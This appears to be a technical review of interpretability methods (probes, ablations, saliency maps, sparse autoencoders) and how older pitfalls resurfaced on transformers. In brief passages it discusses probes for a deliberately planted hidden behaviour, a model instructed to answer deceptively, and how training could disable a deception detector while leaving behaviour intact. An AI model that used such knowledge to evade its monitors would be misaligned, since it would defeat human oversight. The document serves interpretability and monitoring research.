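# Known pitfalls of neural network analysis methods and their rediscovery on transformers

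## What do probes, ablations and saliency maps measure?

Interpretability researchers study what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and how those numbers lead to an output. People design the training procedure but don't write the computation it produces, so researchers have to work that computation out afterwards. Probes, ablations and saliency maps are among the most common tools for doing this. All three are older than the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Neuroscience researchers use a method similar to probes, fitting linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers working on older kinds of network documented several ways these tools mislead, and some of the same errors then turned up on transformers.

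### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The activation of a part of the network is the vector of numbers it outputs for a given input.

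Network architectures differ mostly in which parts of the input a single layer can combine. A convolutional network, long the standard choice for images, slides small filters across the picture, so a unit in an early layer responds to one small patch, and information from distant patches is combined only several layers later. A recurrent network reads a sequence in order and keeps a hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the current word. Information about the first word of a sentence must therefore persist through forty-nine updates to affect the network's state at the fiftieth word.

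*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and convolution. Its attention layers connect every position in the text directly to every other, so the longest path between two positions stays constant as the text gets longer. In a recurrent network, that path grows in proportion to the text's length, and in the best convolutional designs it grows with the logarithm of the length. Each attention layer has several heads (eight in the original model) that work in parallel. For each token, meaning a word or a piece of one, a head computes weights over the positions it can access and takes a weighted average of information from them. MLPs, small networks that process each position separately, sit between the attention layers.

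Neither attention layers nor MLPs replace the vector at a position. They add to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a normalisation step, the vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. They traced the idea back to earlier recurrent networks and to ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, but pointed out that even ResNets apply nonlinear functions along the stream, whereas a transformer's stream is purely additive.

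Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so information can remain readable long after the model last uses it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the model's final scores for the next token as a sum of direct contributions, one from each head, one from each MLP and one from the input itself. Deleting one of these terms to study the model also changes other contributions, because every later layer then receives a different input.

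### Three measurements on one small network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences between the methods easier to see. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 or 2, then three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(5) = 5

y = h₃ − 4h₁ + 0·h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
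| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The output depends only on x₁. Unit h₂ copies x₂, but its output weight is zero. Unit h₃ equals 5 for every input.

**The probe.** A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's activations h. A linear probe has the form

ẑ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are the probe's own learned numbers and g turns the result into a prediction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied such probes to convolutional image classifiers. They trained each probe separately, so that it could not influence the network, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a building-up computation.

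Suppose the property is "x₂ equals 2". The probe ẑ = ½h₂ returns 1 whenever that is true and 0 whenever it is false, so its accuracy is 100%, but x₂ has no effect on y. The probe's accuracy shows that someone who has the labels can read the property out of the activations with a simple function, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

A linear probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio noted that a deeper layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, since it receives only that layer's output. Yet the error of their probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

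The stronger claim is that the network knows the property or computes with it. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a linear probe on layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies. It concludes that "the model is determining the truth of a statement already" in its early to middle layers, even where the final answer is wrong. The probe's accuracy is good evidence that a linear classifier can separate the two kinds of statement at that layer. It doesn't show whether later layers use the direction the probe found, or whether the probe detected truth or something correlated with truth in that dataset.

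**The ablation.** An ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output, and the researcher then looks at what changes. If f is the network, M the chosen measure of its output, and v the value that overwrites component S, the effect on input x is

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← v)).

The formula doesn't specify the value v. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation to the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation to the component's value on another input.

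In the small network, M is y. On the input (2, 2), where y = 5, zero ablation of h₃ lowers the output to 0, an effect of 5. Zero ablation of h₁ has no effect, because h₁ is already 0, so only h₃ looks important. Mean ablation reverses this. Replacing h₃ with its average of 5 has no effect, because h₃ is already 5, but replacing h₁ with its average of 0.5 lowers the output to 3, an effect of 2. Resample ablation of h₁ has an effect of either 0 or 4, depending on which input the researcher draws.

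Each of these figures is correct for the particular replacement used. But h₃ carries no information about the input, so its large score under zero ablation comes entirely from forcing it to a value that it never takes. An activation unlike any that the network produces on ordinary inputs is called off-distribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm from feeding later layers a misleading replacement value. They then searched for the constant that does the least harm to each component of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the damage under this constant was only 11.1% of that under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They argue that the rest of the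 damage under zero and mean ablation is spoofing.

People still often read a large effect as proof that the network needs the component. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as setting outputs to zero and says it effectively answers the question "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?" In the small network, this rule would pick out h₃, the only unit that doesn't respond to the input.

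**The saliency map.** A saliency map gives each pixel or token a score that is meant to say how much it mattered to the output. (Some researchers have read a transformer's attention weights in the same way.) The basic version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input:

saliency of input i = |∂y/∂xᵢ|, evaluated at the given input.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) derives the gradient saliency map from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, so the paper approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Language models take discrete tokens, which can't be changed by a tiny amount, so researchers differentiate with respect to each token's embedding vector and, as Ferrando and colleagues describe, reduce the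 result to one number per token.

On the input (2, 2), the small network's saliency map is blank. The score of 0 for x₂ is reasonable. The score for x₁ is also 0, because h₁ is off and a slight change to x₁ does not switch it back on, but lowering x₁ to 0 takes the output from 5 to 1. On the input (0, 2), the score for x₁ is 4. Extrapolating that slope to x₁ = 2 gives a rise of 8, but the true rise is 4. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change at one point, and larger changes can have quite different effects.

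The usual stronger reading is that the highlighted region is what the network looked at, or the reason for its answer. Simonyan and colleagues already move toward this reading in the 2013 paper. They observe that a large gradient marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and then say one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. Their localisation results gave this expectation some support. Using saliency maps as a starting point for a colour-based segmentation, they located objects in a public competition with 46.4% error, against 50.0% for their own fully supervised entry the year before. That is a respectable result for a network trained without object outlines. It shows that high saliency often falls on the object, but it doesn't show why the network chose the class.

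### From the measurement to the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this gap with a ladder from the theory of causal inference. The lowest rung holds associations, such as an activation predicting a behaviour. The middle rung holds interventions, which show that changing the activation changes the behaviour on average over the tested inputs. The top rung holds counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened on one particular input had the activation been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If overwriting the activations produces refusals, researchers have found a way to cause refusal under the tested conditions, but they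 have not shown that the model itself refuses this way or that the intervention will hold up against a new kind of attack.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how common the mismatch is. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This figure is uncertain because the annotators had to assign everyday verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder, and one paper may use a verb out of habit while another uses it to make a causal claim. A paper can also contain an overreadable sentence even though its findings are sound.

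For some purposes, such as monitoring, it is enough that a probe can read the relevant information from a model. Barez and colleagues, for example, discuss probes that detect almost perfectly when a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour is about to show it. But being able to read information from a model doesn't establish the mechanism behind its behaviour, even when the explanation looks plausible. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports two ways of explaining transformers that both looked convincing under standard evaluation, until tests of their assumptions showed that much of the result came from properties of the datasets and the methods.

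### What counts as a rediscovery

Here, an error on transformers that resembles an older one counts as a rediscovery only if there are three dated things: a published warning about the method from an earlier setting, a later transformer study whose conclusion was subject to that warning, and a still later correction that supplied the missing check and showed how much of the conclusion held up. Without the correction, we know only that the study's conclusion might be wrong.

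The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the value that replaces a unit's activation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warned of this in work on convolutional networks, adding that a value far outside the unit's normal range would probably hurt performance drastically. In its own comparison, zero did significantly less damage than the mean, and it gave no general verdict against zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stated, in work on language models, that zeros are typically off-distribution for networks trained without randomly dropping layers.

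*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures the importance of language model components with zero ablation, but it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. It therefore follows the earlier warning and is not a case of rediscovery. A rediscovery would need a transformer study that based its conclusion on one replacement value, followed by an experiment in which another value changed that conclusion.

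The test excludes failures where researchers knew the warning and went ahead anyway, for instance by citing it and then leaving out the check. These cases need a different remedy, since telling people what they already know is unlikely to help. A citation is decent evidence that researchers knew of a warning, but the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in practice because researchers may also know of a warning without citing it.

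Other failures may be new because they depend on something older networks lacked. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to put another model's activations into words. Such a model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and explain the prompt instead, in which case its fluent answer is weak evidence of what the other model was computing. An image classifier that outputs only class scores cannot fail in this way. The broader worry that researchers credit the network with a result produced by the analysis tool is much older, and it first became pressing with probes.

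## Does a model use the information that a probe can read?

Neuroscientists faced the problem that information can be readable without being used before anyone probed a transformer. It arose because they often took a linear classifier's success on brain scans as evidence of what a brain region represents.

### Brain decoding

*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2007 study in which Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people who were sorting shapes into three categories. A classifier could tell the categories apart from activity in several areas of the brain. Its mistakes often matched the person's when it used activity from the lateral occipital cortex, but didn't correlate with them when it used activity from the retinotopic cortex, which preserves the layout of the visual field. The classifier could read information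 about shape from both areas, but only the lateral occipital cortex showed any sign that the person used that information to answer.

De-Wit and colleagues argue that this can happen because a signal is information only for some receiver, and in a decoding study the receiver is the experimenter. A classifier can pool activity across all of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But a neuron in V2, the next stage, takes input from only a small region of V1, so it may not have access to the pattern the classifier uses.

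*Decoding the Brain*, a critique of the same practice, rejects what it calls the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is good evidence that the pattern represents the information. Neuroscientists accepted this inference because they mostly used linear classifiers, and they thought the brain could plausibly do something similar and so read whatever a linear classifier could. The paper argues that even linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they exploit any combination of signals that separates the conditions. In fMRI data from Seymour and colleagues, for instance, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT, although V5/MT is the area specialised for motion.

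If a decoder makes the same mistakes as a person, that is better evidence that the brain uses the decoded information than successful decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. The decoded region may carry information that reliably tracks what the brain uses without supplying it. A mismatch doesn't rule out use either, because V1 sends its output mainly to other visual areas, which may transform the information before it affects a decision. Testing whether the brain uses the information requires changing the activity and measuring the effects downstream, which is easy in an artificial network but hard to do precisely in a human brain.

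### Changing what the probe reads

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied subject-verb agreement in an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell that carries information from word to word. They used sentences where a noun of the other number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is", and trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's internal states. Probes on the second layer's memory cell were right 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65% of the time where it gave the wrong form a higher probability.

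They began with much the same assumption as the brain decoders. If a probe succeeds, they wrote, this supports the view that the network is "computing or keeping track of the hypothesised information". But they went on to test it. After the LSTM had processed the subject, they stopped it, measured the probe's error L against the correct number, and shifted the activations h slightly in the direction that reduced the error:

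h′ = h − 0.5 · ∂L/∂h.

Then they let the LSTM finish the sentence. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The shift barely affected how well the LSTM predicted the other words.

This is good evidence that the activations the probe reads can influence a verb several words later. It is weaker evidence of how much the unaltered LSTM relies on them, because the researchers used the correct answer to adjust the activations, and such a change can affect the verb through a route that the network hardly uses by itself.

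### A toy network with two copies

Two hidden numbers are enough to show how a probe can go wrong. Let z be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let the network's output be simply y = h₁. On 20 inputs, the activations are:

| Number of inputs | z | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

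A linear probe trained on h₁ and h₂ will learn ẑ = h₂, which is right on all 20 inputs, whereas h₁ is right on only 18. The probe's prediction also agrees with the network's output on 90% of the inputs. A researcher could easily conclude that the network gets the subject's number from h₂ and occasionally makes an error afterwards.

Replacing h₂ with its average, 0, makes the probe fail but doesn't change y on any input. Replacing h₁ with its average, also 0, removes the network's answer but leaves the probe's accuracy at 100%. The probe therefore reads the information from h₂, while the network uses a noisier copy in h₁.

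The network does use the subject's number, though, through h₁. So it uses the property without using this direction. An experiment on a real network may test either kind of use, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing which.

### Properties that training did not require

Nobody knows in advance which properties a real network needs. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed this by building training sets in which a chosen property never varied, so it could not help the model with its task. The task was natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense (69,652 sentence pairs). In others every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every object was singular (43,178).

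They trained one set of sentence encoders on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both. The encoders were bidirectional LSTMs and a model that adds up word vectors. Random guessing would score 50% on the probing tasks. For an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on past-tense sentences alone. Across encoders and all three properties, scores under the two kinds of training never differed by more than 2.6 points.

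Much of the information that probes could read came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the encoders' input, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the embeddings were randomly initialised instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the averaging LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, probe accuracy stayed above chance and was about the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Whether a probe's accuracy depends on training at all is a separate question, which requires both control tasks with meaningless labels and comparisons with untrained networks.

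Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial version of the task so that they would know what information the network needed. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The presence of the c didn't affect the answer, yet a probe could detect it from the LSTM's representation well above chance. Smaller representations held less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

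These results show that probe accuracy would be about the same whether or not ordinary inference models ignored tense. They don't prove that the models do ignore it. None of the encoders was a transformer, so someone still had to run an equivalent test on transformers.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The method removed a property from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT then predicted words less well. If it did, BERT had presumably been using the property.

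The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights W, to predict the property from the activations h.
2. Replace h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that WPh = 0. The probe can now read nothing.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

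On the toy network, INLP would first remove h₂. Because h₁ still predicts z 90% of the time, INLP would then remove h₁ too, which would destroy the output. Amnesic probing therefore measures the effect of removing every linearly readable form of the property, not just the first probe's direction. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for BERT's last layer as percentages. BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

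| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (dependency label) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
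| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but that doesn't help the model predict words. Probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information very slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to this point in the network. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.871), but six is a small sample, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738.

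BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions will damage performance on almost any task, whatever those directions encode. Elazar and colleagues saw a sign of this when they supplied the removed labels as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered to more than 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three of the properties with gentler removal methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also uses the labels, and provably erases all linearly readable information about the property. Each method removes 41 directions for grammatical relations,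 while INLP removed 779 in the repeated experiment. The table shows word accuracy after each removal, with the matching random control in parentheses.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

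With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties. This is expected for grammatical relations, because removing 779 random directions removes all 768 dimensions. With the gentler methods, removing targeted directions did more damage in every case.

The repeat still supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these three properties, but the effects are smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowers word accuracy by about 7 to 15 points, not 87. Probe accuracy still doesn't match the effect of removal. Coarse part of speech is the easiest of the three to read, yet removing it lowers word accuracy the least, although it also has the fewest labels and so loses the fewest directions. The repeat didn't include phrase boundaries, but INLP removed so few directions there that excess damage is a smaller worry.

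Elazar and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 claim by Tenney and colleagues, who had used probes to argue that BERT resembles a traditional language-processing pipeline, with parts of speech handled in early layers. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer at a time. The largest drop in performance, 41 points, came at layer 11 of 12, although a probe could read the property with over 80% accuracy at every layer. For named entities, both methods indicated that late layers matter most.

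Neuroscientists had published warnings in 2007 and 2016, before Tenney and colleagues drew their conclusion about BERT in 2019. Elazar and colleagues therefore rediscovered a known problem when they corrected part of that conclusion in 2020. Their correction also has weaknesses. They used a smaller version of BERT than Tenney and colleagues had, and they relied on INLP. Also, when they hid the word that BERT was predicting, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, which is closer to the pipeline picture.

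### Counting in a vision transformer

Removal experiments mostly reveal information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found information that the model uses but a probe can't read. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, to count black shapes on an empty background, and it reached 100% accuracy. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the output layer of a standard vision transformer reads only that token.

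Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens. They also used activation patching, copying a token's activation from a run on one image into the same layer of a run on another. In one case, the first image contained shapes A and B, and the second contained only A, which looked the same in both. Copying A's activation from the first run into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2 when done in the middle layers. A's token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, even though probes could read the count from such tokens only poorly.

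In the final layers, by contrast, probes read the count from shape tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The model's architecture explains part of this. A shape token can affect the answer only if a later attention layer carries its information to CLS, so the information it holds after the last attention layer has no effect. Similarly, an experimenter decoding from V1 can read a pattern that no later stage receives. For the CLS token in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing to it, so a transplanted count doesn't last. They call this explanation preliminary.

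"Poorly readable" also depends on the probe. These probes were linear and trained on about 750 images, and a stronger probe might recover more from the middle layers. But the patching results in images with more shapes are consistent with these tokens holding only a rough count. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, patching the shared shape raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3.

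### Accuracy and steering across language models

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared reading and influence in four language models, using facts such as "Paris is part of France". For each larger category c they estimated a direction v_c in the model's activations. Their accuracy score is the share of items for which the best-matching direction names the right category. To measure causal effect, they tried to replace one category with another at every layer:

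h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old),

where β sets the strength. The attempt succeeds if the model then gives the new category a higher probability than the old one.

For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on accuracy and 0.65 on causal effect, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. For persons and their occupations, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B had the same accuracy, 0.92, but causal effects of 0.69 and 0.46. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated directions succeeded 56% of the time and random directions of the same length 0.14% of the time, so disturbing the model alone doesn't explain the successes.

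The low score means that these particular directions are a poor way to control Qwen3 14B. The model may still use information about what kind of organism something is. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the models had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so it must use some information to answer them. The toy network had the same problem, but in Qwen3 14B nobody knows where the counterpart of h₁ is.

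### A truth probe on Gemma

People are especially tempted to interpret probe results causally when the probed property is truth. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* claims that by its middle layers, Llama-3-8B has computed whether a statement is true.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on another model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". The probe's direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing that direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the answers, so it does affect behaviour here, though most answers didn't depend on it.

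They then asked which parts of the activation were responsible. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, called features, each with a strength fᵢ. The probe's reading is then roughly

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and once by how much a small change in the feature's strength changes the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

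Subtracting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and subtracting 54 flipped up to 27%. Equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only features flipped 8.5%, and random features still flipped 1%.

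The result counts against picking features only by their alignment with a probe, because alignment doesn't reflect whether a feature is active. A set of 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, so the probe still helped find features that affect the model's answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also argue that the shared features contain most of the probe direction's causal effect, since removing 16 of them flipped 12% of answers, two-thirds of the 18% flipped by removing the whole direction. This claim is harder to accept, because removing those 16 features shifted the probe's reading by only about 5%. The features probably act largely through other directions that they also contribute to. Removing them also did not make the model honest. Of 90 flipped answers in a set of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

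### Probes used only as detectors

If a probe is used only as a detector, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe reads. De-Wit and colleagues accept this for brain scans. If the aim is to detect a lie, or to find out whether a coma patient is conscious, the experimenter is the intended receiver and only needs to be able to decode the signal. Likewise, a probe that detects deception in a language model only needs to be right on new inputs.

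That seems correct, but being right on new inputs is hard, because a probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the property in its training data. Tiwari and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes turned out to detect the format of a task instead of the kind of reasoning. High accuracy also doesn't show which features a probe relies on. When Tiwari and colleagues trained another type of truth probe with different penalties on large weights, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely. Two such probes could test equally well and still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

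A probe can also detect a property accurately without predicting the model's behaviour. When the model was instructed to deceive, the Gemma probe identified true statements almost perfectly, but the model answered only 40% of them correctly. Catching lies therefore requires comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer, because the reading indicates only whether the statement is true.

Whether the model uses the information a probe reads matters again if the model changes. Subtracting the probe-only features from Gemma moved the probe's reading by 24% but flipped only 6% of answers. Further training could in principle do something similar, disturbing the signal a detector relies on while leaving the behaviour mostly intact. A detector that reads information the model uses would be harder to disable this way without also changing the behaviour.

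Finally, if a probe or classifier fails to find information, that is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Decoding the Brain* describes recordings from macaques in which individual neurons distinguished one face from another, while a classifier using fMRI scans of the same region could not. Similarly, in the middle layers of the counting transformer, probes read the count poorly from tokens that could change the model's answer.

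## Do these methods find structure in untrained networks?

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can decode properties that a network did not need for its training task. A simpler control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. If the probe scores just as well there, its success on the trained network may not depend on what the network learned.

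### Why random weights preserve information

A random network still computes a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same activations and different inputs nearly always give different ones. In an untrained language model, each word's embedding is a random vector, but "cat" gets the same vector every time. Anything a researcher can predict from the word, they can therefore also predict from its vector.

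Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, with "cat" at (0.5, −1) and "runs" at (1, 2). The probe w = (1, −0.5) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "runs", so it looks like a noun detector. Now add a random layer,

h = e + ReLU(We), where W has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

"Cat" stays at (0.5, −1) and "runs" moves to (4, 3). The old probe no longer works, but a retrained one, w = (6/11, −8/11), again returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "runs".

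On the original embeddings, the probe (0.5, 0.25) returns the opposite labels just as reliably, so the result isn't specific to nouns. If up to d words have random embeddings in d dimensions, those embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, and a linear probe can give the words any labels. Real vocabularies are much larger than d, but common words make up a large share of ordinary text, so a probe that labels those correctly will already score well. This is also easier in a transformer than in most architectures, because the original embedding stays in the residual stream.

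Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for something else, a set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show why random weights can preserve this kind of structure too. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of mostly inactive features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

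Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same sparse features z are still there, and they now point along the columns of WD.

This argument covers only a linear step, so Heap and colleagues also passed sparse toy data and Gaussian noise through a small random network with ReLUs, and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. The SAEs needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the noise inputs, but most of this difference disappeared in the outputs. They take this as a sign that random networks make their outputs fairly sparse whatever the input. Random networks might therefore preserve sparse structure in language, create some of their own, or both. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

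### Untrained encoders and meaningless labels

Researchers ran this control early on recurrent networks. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau et al., 2018) compared sentence representations from trained and untrained encoders, and found that probes did surprisingly well on some of the untrained ones. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that randomly initialised LSTMs did strikingly well on syntactic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, but that the effect disappeared when the probe had less training data. This may be because, as in the toy example, a probe on random vectors can tag only the words it saw labelled in training, so with less data it recognises fewer words.

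Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and made the labels meaningless instead. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising words, so they defined

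selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For example, a probe that scored 95% on real part-of-speech tags and 90% on random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% accuracy would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech in an organised way.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Probes with a hidden layer were accurate but not very selective. Linear probes were almost as accurate and much more selective. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. A researcher who ranked the layers by accuracy alone might have credited the first layer with grammatical information when the probe was partly just recognising words.

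*LLMs Explain't* applies a related control to BERT's input embeddings. It predicts the properties that people associate with a word from the word's embedding, then repeats the test with the properties shuffled across words. On a set of 541 concepts, the mapping from embeddings to properties scored 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random dense values. On a set of continuous ratings, the scores were 0.74, 0.30 and 0.01.

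The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but they are less than half as high. Its point about ceilings is better supported. On the 541 concepts, predicting the property table from itself with the same method scored only 0.27, and 0.13 after shuffling, so both mappings came fairly close to the best the method could do. Replacing each concept's true category with a random one also lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. The embeddings clearly have some connection to the real properties, but the raw score overstates it, because a good part of the score remains when the connection is removed.

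### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

These controls were well established for probes by the time SAEs became popular. An SAE has two parts:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder determines which features are active on an activation x and how strongly. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of z at zero. This training uses no labels, so there are none to shuffle. Researchers often judge the features by automated interpretability instead. A language model writes a short description of a feature from passages where it is active, and a language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature counts as interpretable if the predictions are good.

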